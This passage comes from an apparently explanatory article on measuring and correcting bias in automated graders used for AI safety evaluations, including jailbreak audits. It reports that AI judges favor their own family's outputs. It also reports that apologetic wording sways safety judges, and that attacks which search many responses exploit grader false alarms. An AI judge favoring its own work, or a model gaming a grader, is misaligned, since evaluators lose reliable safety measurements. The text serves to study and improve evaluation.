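To see how large the effect can be, suppose a second grader has the same sensitivity and specificity as the grader in the running example, so it is right about 93% of transcripts in a random sample. Among the transcripts that the first grader flagged, it also flags 95% of the unsafe ones and 80% of the safe ones. On a balanced set of those transcripts, its accuracy would be the average of 95% and 20%, or 57.5%.

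Two of the four graders also appear in Wan and colleagues' comparison from the first section, where the responses had not been filtered this way. When accuracy on harmful responses and accuracy on harmless responses were weighted equally, Llama Guard 3 scored 96% and the HarmBench classifier 78%. The attacks were different and a single researcher labeled the responses, but neither grader was close to chance.

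Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used the WildGuard classifier to detect refusals by small models under attack and compared its labels with human labels. Its weighted accuracy was 88%, but its precision on jailbreak prompts was only about 58–60%. Recognizing a refusal is also easier than recognizing harm.

All four graders in the audit are older, specialized classifiers, so the results may not carry over to the frontier models that evaluators now use as graders. The human labels counted any compliance with a request as harmful, even if it was partial or the instructions would not have worked. A grader built to detect usable harmful content would disagree with some of these labels because it applies a different criterion, much like the graders in the hallucination study.

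The paper also reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). These percentages are swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper calls the split relatively balanced, but almost four in five of the labeled responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless.

#### When the grader picks the responses

The "coin flip" result is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary transcripts, though it may be a fair one for evaluations in which the grader's own score decides which responses count. Some attacks generate many responses to one request and succeed if the grader flags any of them. Others use the grader's score to improve the next attempt. Both tend to find responses that the grader wrongly labels harmful.

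False alarms add up quickly in such a search. The grader in the running example flags 6.25% of safe transcripts. If its errors were independent, a model that gave ten safe responses to a request would have a 48% chance of being flagged at least once, and one that gave 100 would have a 99.8% chance. With 10,000 attempts, even a grader with a specificity of 99.9% would almost certainly raise a false alarm. Errors on similar responses are correlated, so the real increase would be slower.

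In one of the audit's comparisons, the attack that sampled most heavily had the highest success rate according to the grader, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision. This correction ignores misses, as the section on choosing reviews explains. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. The equivalent for an audit is to have people review responses that the search selected, since a grader's error rate on ordinary responses is weak evidence of its error rate on these.

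They also suggest limiting the benchmark to requests that graders handle well. Keeping only the 41 of 100 requests that graders handle best raises average accuracy to 70%. But the unsafe rate then covers only those requests, which probably exclude the subtler harms.

### Agreement among graders

In the jailbreak audit, agreement among automated graders was not a good sign of accuracy, so evaluators who can't run a human audit for every new model may not be able to rely on comparing several graders instead. For some requests, the graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. If their errors were independent, each grader's accuracy would have stayed about the same when the other three were all wrong, but one grader's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% in those cases.

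Newer graders have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures how often language-model judges make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two responses. For frontier judges from different companies, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 on a general benchmark, about the same as between two Gemini models. Six frontier judges provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the frontier judges lost most of their accuracy advantage over weaker, openly available models.

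Variety among the judges helps more than their quality. The errors of frontier and open judges were correlated at only 0.07 on the general benchmark. Adding five open judges to the six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on that benchmark and from 2.0 to 3.1 on the safety data. A mixed panel is useful for warning, since a new disagreement between its members suggests that something has changed, but it can't replace human reviewers as the standard for measuring bias.

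*aipsy-judge* (2026) advises against averaging frontier judges for a similar reason. It tested three of them on conversations about mental health and found none reliable for grading safety. The failures became visible only when the researchers looked at each grading criterion separately, which is another reason to test by group. However, the comparison relies on a single psychologist's ratings, so some of the apparent errors could be the psychologist's.

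### Style and self-preference

A grader's error rates can change just because a new model words its responses differently. In an experiment from *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, adding an apology to the start of a response shifted safety judges' preferences by up to 98%. Training a model to apologize more could therefore change its measured safety even if it still complies with the same requests.

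Style also matters when the grader and the tested model are related. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, yet models preferred their own output to better human work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a typical gap in quality from an earlier round, when Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart and a human designer made a clean one. A grader that preferred its own work might choose the cluttered chart.

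Better models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less prone to self-preference, and sometimes more prone.

Other results are less consistent. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in 90 texts by models from the same three companies, on a scale from 0 to 10. After allowing for how strict each grader was and how well each company's models wrote, GPT gave its own family's texts 0.34 points extra and Gemini gave 0.55, while Claude took off 0.28. Gemini favored its own family on all 30 topics, and Claude marked its own down on 25 of them.

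In Valjakka and colleagues' data, Gemma-2-9B with the first prompt was also harsher on its own answers than on those of the other two models. Evaluators therefore have to measure the bias for each pair of grader and tested model, rather than assume that a grader will favor its own family and subtract a standard amount.

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested four models on tasks where a program could check the answer. Each model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, then accepted or rejected an edit that fixed it. The models showed little or no preference for their own drafts. Self-preference may be weaker when the criterion is clear, which would help safety grading with precise rules, but many safety judgments are more like rating an essay than checking a word limit.

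Popov also changed only a text's filename, for example to suggest that a person or a particular model had written it. The average effects were small, mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the effects on single documents were sometimes larger. Across four human-written documents, labeling a text as Claude's instead of a rival's lowered Claude's score by 0.10 points on average, but it lowered the score by 0.56 points for one document and raised it by 0.75 for another. An audit that pooled the four documents would have missed these larger effects.

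Even the way a text reaches the grader can affect its score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave one of these documents an average writing-quality score of 3.6 through an outside service, 5.6 when another Claude model passed on the text, and 4.8 when it read the same text from an uploaded file. Safety labels may be more stable, but it still seems wise to audit the grader again when the interface changes, as with a new version.

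### A regression for several biases at once

The group test handles one kind of grouping at a time, but an evaluation may involve several models, subjects and graders whose effects can overlap. If model A's responses are longer than model B's, a bias against long responses will look like a bias against model A.

The UK AI Security Institute's regression framework, which the first two sections mentioned, can separate such effects. Dubois and colleagues predict each grade from who gave it and what it was given to. For yes/no grades, the basic version is

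log-odds of an "unsafe" grade = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The grader effect shows whether the automated grader is generally stricter than people, and the model effect shows whether one model is less safe than another. The grader-by-model effect shows whether the grader is stricter toward one model in particular, which is how self-preference would appear. Analysts can add terms for length or subject. An updated version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and also lets analysts simulate what the grades would be without a particular bias.

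The framework can show why graders disagree. In one example, human and automated graders had very low agreement. The regression showed that people consistently gave higher scores, so the low agreement was not necessarily a sign of careless grading. Agreement was much higher after the researchers removed each grader's average strictness from the simulated scores.

Another advantage is partial pooling. When there are several graders of the same type, the statistical model estimates each one's strictness partly from its own grades and partly from the others', which makes the estimates more stable for graders with few grades. Partial pooling could also help an audit with many tested models and only 50 or 100 reviews for each. But it assumes that the tested models resemble each other, and that assumption is most likely to fail for an unusual new model.

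All the published examples use simulated data, so they show how to apply the method but not how biased real graders are. The log-odds scale also needs care in safety audits. The running example's grader turns a true rate of 20% into 23%, a shift of 0.18 in log-odds. It turns a true rate of 2% into 7.9%, a shift of 1.44. The regression would therefore show a large grader-by-model effect between a risky model and a safe one, even though the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both.

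The scale also affects what counts as a negligible bias. Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention that treats effects between about −0.18 and +0.18 in log-odds as too small to matter. By that standard, a bias that raises a rate from 20% to 23% would barely qualify as negligible. Evaluators who use the regression should therefore convert its results back to percentage points and compare them with their own equivalence margin.

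## Relying on the grader after it passes

After testing a grader, evaluators still have to report an unsafe rate. An obvious and seemingly cautious rule is to report the automated estimate if the test does not reject and the human-only estimate if it does. Statisticians call a test used this way a pretest, and economists often use Hausman's test as one to choose between random effects and fixed effects. Choosing the estimate this way makes the reported margin of error unreliable.

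Suppose the running example's grader overstates the unsafe rate by 3 points. The raw test on 400 reviews passes it about two-thirds of the time. Each time it passes, the evaluators report 23% plus or minus 0.8 points, an interval that almost never contains the true 20%. With the paired test, they still make this mistake more than a third of the time.

The raw test also tends to reject when the reviewers' sample happens to contain too few unsafe transcripts, because that widens the gap between the human and grader estimates. The human-only estimates that follow a rejection are therefore too low, averaging about 17.8%, although the human-only estimate is unbiased over all samples. The paired test mostly avoids this bias.

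The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true unsafe rate under each rule, assuming the standard errors from the running example.

| True bias (points) | Rule with the raw test | Rule with the paired test | Always the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 36% | 41% | 95% |
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 95% |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | 69% | 92% | 95% |

Both rules do well when there is no bias and fairly well when the bias is large enough to be obvious. They do worst at a bias of about 1.5 to 2 points, which is large compared with the automated estimate's margin of error but too small for the test to detect reliably.

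No audit of realistic size can justify the automated interval's margin of 0.8 points for this grader. A bias of only half a point reduces the interval's coverage from 95% to 78%. Detecting a bias that small 80% of the time would take about 22,000 reviews, more than twice the number of transcripts in the evaluation.

### Pretests in panel data

The best evidence on Hausman pretests comes from panel data, where researchers observe the same people several times. *The impact of a Hausman pretest, applied to panel data* (Kabaila, Mainzer and Farchione, 2014) examines the usual rule, which is to use the random effects interval if the test does not reject and the fixed effects interval otherwise. In one simulated setting, with 100 people observed three times each and a pretest at the 5% level, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 75% of the time at the least favorable amount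 of bias.

Raising the pretest's level to 50% brought the coverage much closer to 95%, because the test rejects more often and researchers then use the safer estimate. In the running example, a 50% level would raise the coverage of the raw-test rule from 30% to about 77% when the bias is 3 points. But the worst-case coverage would still be only about 58%, and evaluators would discard the automated estimate half the time even with an unbiased grader.

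The 75% figure does not apply to graders. By the paper's formulas, the random effects interval in that setting is about three-quarters as long as the fixed effects one, so it often contains the true effect despite some bias. In the running example, the automated interval is only about a fifth as long as the human-only one, so passing a biased grader is much more likely to produce an interval that misses the true value.

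Results on real data also depend on the setting. *Conditional assessment of the impact of a Hausman pretest on confidence intervals* (2015), by the same three authors, examines data on airfares and market share. It estimates that the confidence interval constructed after a Hausman pretest had a minimum coverage of about 89–90%. The minimum would have been as low as 19% if the permanent differences between the units in the data had been negligible, because random effects would then have been much more precise than fixed effects. The paper concludes that researchers should not use this interval.

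Researchers willing to accept coverage as low as the rule's minimum in exchange for shorter intervals would do better to skip the test and shorten the fixed effects interval. *The impact of a Hausman pretest on the coverage probability* (2018) compared the rule's intervals with fixed effects intervals shortened until their coverage matched that minimum. The rule's intervals were on average 2 to 4.9 times as long with a 5% pretest, and 1.2 to 1.8 times as long with a 50% pretest.

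### Always reporting the corrected estimate

The simplest alternative is to report the corrected estimate whatever the test shows. In the running example, that estimate is 20%, with an interval from 17.4% to 22.6%. The interval is valid however biased the grader is, because it includes the uncertainty in the measured gap.

This option makes the choice easier than the one economists usually face. Economists who switch from least squares to instrumental variables may lose most of their precision, so they are strongly tempted to keep least squares if the test allows it. Evaluators who give up the plain automated estimate can still use the automated grades in the correction. Their standard error rises from 0.42 to 1.35 points, but their estimate is still more precise than one based on human grades alone.

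Correction is not always worthwhile. Arawjo recommends it when the squared correlation between human and automated grades is at least 0.4. At 0.4, correction makes the human labels about as informative as 1.5 times as many labels without it. Below about 0.2, the human grades alone are likely to do as well. Even at 0.4, the gain can be small in absolute terms. With 30 human labels and 300 automated grades, it is equivalent to only about 17 extra human labels. The grader in the running example has a squared correlation of 0.63, well above the 0.4 threshold.

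### Shrinking between the estimates

A pretest forces an all-or-nothing choice, so a gap just below the threshold leads to one estimate and a gap just above it to another. Shrinkage replaces this jump with a weighted average that gives the automated estimate less weight as the gap grows. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, use the weight

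w = [V(unbiased) − Cov] / [gap² + V(gap)]

where Cov is the covariance between the two estimates and V(gap) is the variance of their difference. The formula comes from minimizing the average squared error, with the observed gap in place of the unknown bias.

In the running example, we can shrink the corrected estimate of 20% toward the automated one, which is 3 points higher. The weight on the automated estimate is 0.000168 / (0.0009 + 0.000173), or about 0.16, which gives 20% + 0.16 × 3 points, or 20.5%. If the gap had been 1 point, the weight would have been about 0.62.

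The next table compares each method's typical error (the square root of its average squared error), which includes both bias and random scatter. The figures again assume the running example's standard errors, and both pretest rules use the human-only estimate after a rejection.

| Method | No bias | 1-point bias | 3-point bias | 6-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated estimate | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
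| Human-only estimate | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rule with the raw test | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Rule with the paired test | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Corrected estimate | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Corrected, shrunk toward automated | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

With a 3-point bias, both pretest rules do worse than ignoring the automated grades. The paired rule does well if the grader is unbiased, but evaluators who knew that would not need a test. Shrinkage does slightly better than the corrected estimate when the bias is below about 2 points and slightly worse when it is above that. Oberst and colleagues call this break-even point the bias threshold.

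Oberst and colleagues explain that no method of combining the estimates can always improve on the unbiased one, because the biased one could be an arbitrary constant unrelated to the true value. In their simulations, the methods did worst at moderate biases that are hard to detect. Their own estimator had a higher bias threshold than the alternatives in every setting, though in one illustrative setting its worst case was about the same as that of a rule based on testing. They warn that combining may be a bad idea when the bias is likely to be substantial.

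*Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) uses a different form of shrinkage, soft thresholding. It moves the unbiased estimate toward the precise one by at most a fixed number of standard errors of the gap between the two. If the gap is smaller than this limit, the result is the precise estimate.

One example is a study of how newspapers affect voter turnout. The precise method estimates that an additional newspaper raises turnout by 0.26 percentage points, and the more robust method estimates 0.43, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.14. Hausman's subtraction gives the gap a standard error of about 0.11, so the test does not reject and a pretest would select 0.26. Soft thresholding moves the robust estimate toward the precise one by at most 0.64 of the gap's standard error, or about 0.07, which gives 0.36. A pretest's average squared error can be 75% higher here than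 that of the robust method alone. The adaptive methods' error is 29–39% higher than the robust method's when the bias is large and about 40% lower when there is no bias.

Shrinkage gives a point estimate but no ordinary confidence interval, because the error around the estimate depends on the unknown bias. Oberst and colleagues do not consider intervals. When people will use a reported unsafe rate to make decisions, a valid interval seems more important than a gain of a few tenths of a point.

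### How much bias would change the conclusion

Evaluators can get an interval from a possibly biased estimate if they assume a limit on the bias. *Introducing the b-value* (Lin, Bickel and Ding, 2026) proposes doing this for a range of limits. The interval widens as the assumed limit rises, and eventually includes the value the researchers wanted to rule out. The b-value is the limit at which this happens, measured in standard errors of the unbiased estimate. A large b-value means the conclusion would hold even if the bias were large.

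Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model with an unsafe rate above 18%. In the running example, the human-only and corrected intervals both include 18%, so neither shows whether the model is over the limit. The automated interval lies entirely above 18%, but it is valid only if the grader is unbiased.

The simplest version of the calculation uses the automated estimate alone. If the bias could be as large as B points in either direction, the interval is approximately

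23% ± (B + 0.7) points

where 0.7 is 1.645 standard errors. (The usual 1.96 is unnecessary because a large bias leaves only one side of the interval at risk.) The interval reaches 18% when B is 4.3 points, or about 2.2 standard errors of the human-only estimate. The model is therefore over the limit unless the grader overstates the rate by more than 4.3 points. The paired comparison put the bias between 0.4 and 5.6 points, so this grader could plausibly be that biased.

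Lin and colleagues recommend a soft-thresholding estimate instead, because its interval eventually stops widening, while the interval around a fixed weighted average grows without limit. Their example is a well-known study of schooling and earnings that uses quarter of birth as an instrument. For black men, the instrumental variables estimate was too noisy to rule out that schooling had no effect on earnings. Combining it with least squares ruled this out, provided the bias of least squares was small.

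The b-value doesn't measure the grader's actual bias, so readers still have to judge whether a bias as large as the b-value is plausible. It is therefore most useful when human reviews are scarce or come from an older evaluation. With 400 fresh reviews, the corrected interval already accounts for what they show about the bias.

### Two verdicts that correction changed

Arawjo's paper on the software package evalstats uses a constructed example to show how a grader that looks reliable can hide a real difference. A student building a practice tool for job interviews adds about two dozen style rules to make its written feedback plainer. The student runs both versions on 60 practice sessions, and a language-model judge scores the feedback out of 25. The new version scores 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to +0.98, so the rules appear to make no difference.

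The student then labels 15 sessions for each version by hand. The judge's agreement with these labels is high, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But in the corrected estimate, the new version is 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge gave longer feedback higher scores, and the new rules made the feedback shorter. In the judge's scores, this almost exactly canceled a real improvement of 1.5 points.

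The data are synthetic, and Arawjo chose the size of the length bias to produce this cancellation. Across 60 simulated draws, the judge's estimate averaged +0.24 and the corrected estimate averaged +1.46. Correction reversed the verdict in about 63% of the draws.

A single test for bias on the pooled data would probably have passed this judge. The old version's feedback was longer than average and the new version's was shorter by about the same amount, so the judge overrated the old version and underrated the new one. These biases roughly cancel in the pooled data but add up when the two versions are compared. The correction worked because it used human labels for each version, and the student did not have to suspect a length bias in advance.

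Correction can also remove a false difference. In another demonstration, Arawjo used real grades for 860 student essays on four topics. The average score from six language models differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and the models' agreement with human raters was 0.66, which researchers commonly describe as substantial. But the scores trained raters had given to all the essays did not differ significantly (p = 0.47). The corrected test, which used human grades for 30 essays per topic, also showed no significant difference (p = 0.31). Over 300 different draws of those essays, the corrected analysis produced a false difference 3.7% of the time, the same rate as an analysis of the 30 human grades per topic alone.

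Arawjo concludes that researchers should correct for judge bias no matter how high the agreement is. In simulations with five-point scores, the risk of a false finding from uncorrected grades was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. For yes/no grades, higher agreement lowered the risk, but in one case with strong bias, uncorrected grades still led to false findings about 37% of the time at an agreement of 0.81.

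### What the test is still good for

If evaluators have human grades for the current run, using them to correct the estimate is usually better than using them to decide whether the grader passes. Evaluators can report the corrected and automated estimates side by side to show the measured gap. The test is still useful for other decisions.

One question is whether to repair the grader. Correcting the overall rate doesn't change the individual labels, so people who use the grader to find unsafe transcripts still get its false alarms and misses. A significant gap between the grader and human reviewers is a reason to read the transcripts they disagree on and look for a cause. In the hallucination study, for example, changing the grading criterion in the prompt removed most of GPT-5.4's bias. After such a repair, evaluators need new human reviews.

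The test can also help evaluators choose between graders when later runs will have no human review. They can have two graders label the same audit sample, then compare the graders' biases transcript by transcript. If they plan to correct every run, a grader's correlation with human grades matters more than its bias.

The most consequential decision is whether future runs can use less human review. Without new human grades, evaluators can correct the grader's results only with an old audit, so they have to decide whether to trust the grader. Trusting it requires an equivalence test, not just a failure to reject the hypothesis of no bias. It also requires assuming that neither the grader's error rates nor the unsafe rate will change enough to create a new bias.

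Evaluators can check this assumption with a few reviews in each run, but with 100 random reviews, a paired test would detect a 3-point bias only about 21% of the time. Combining the reviews from four similar runs would raise this to about 63%, if the bias was the same in all four. Evaluators should still look at each run separately, because combining the data could hide a sudden change in one.
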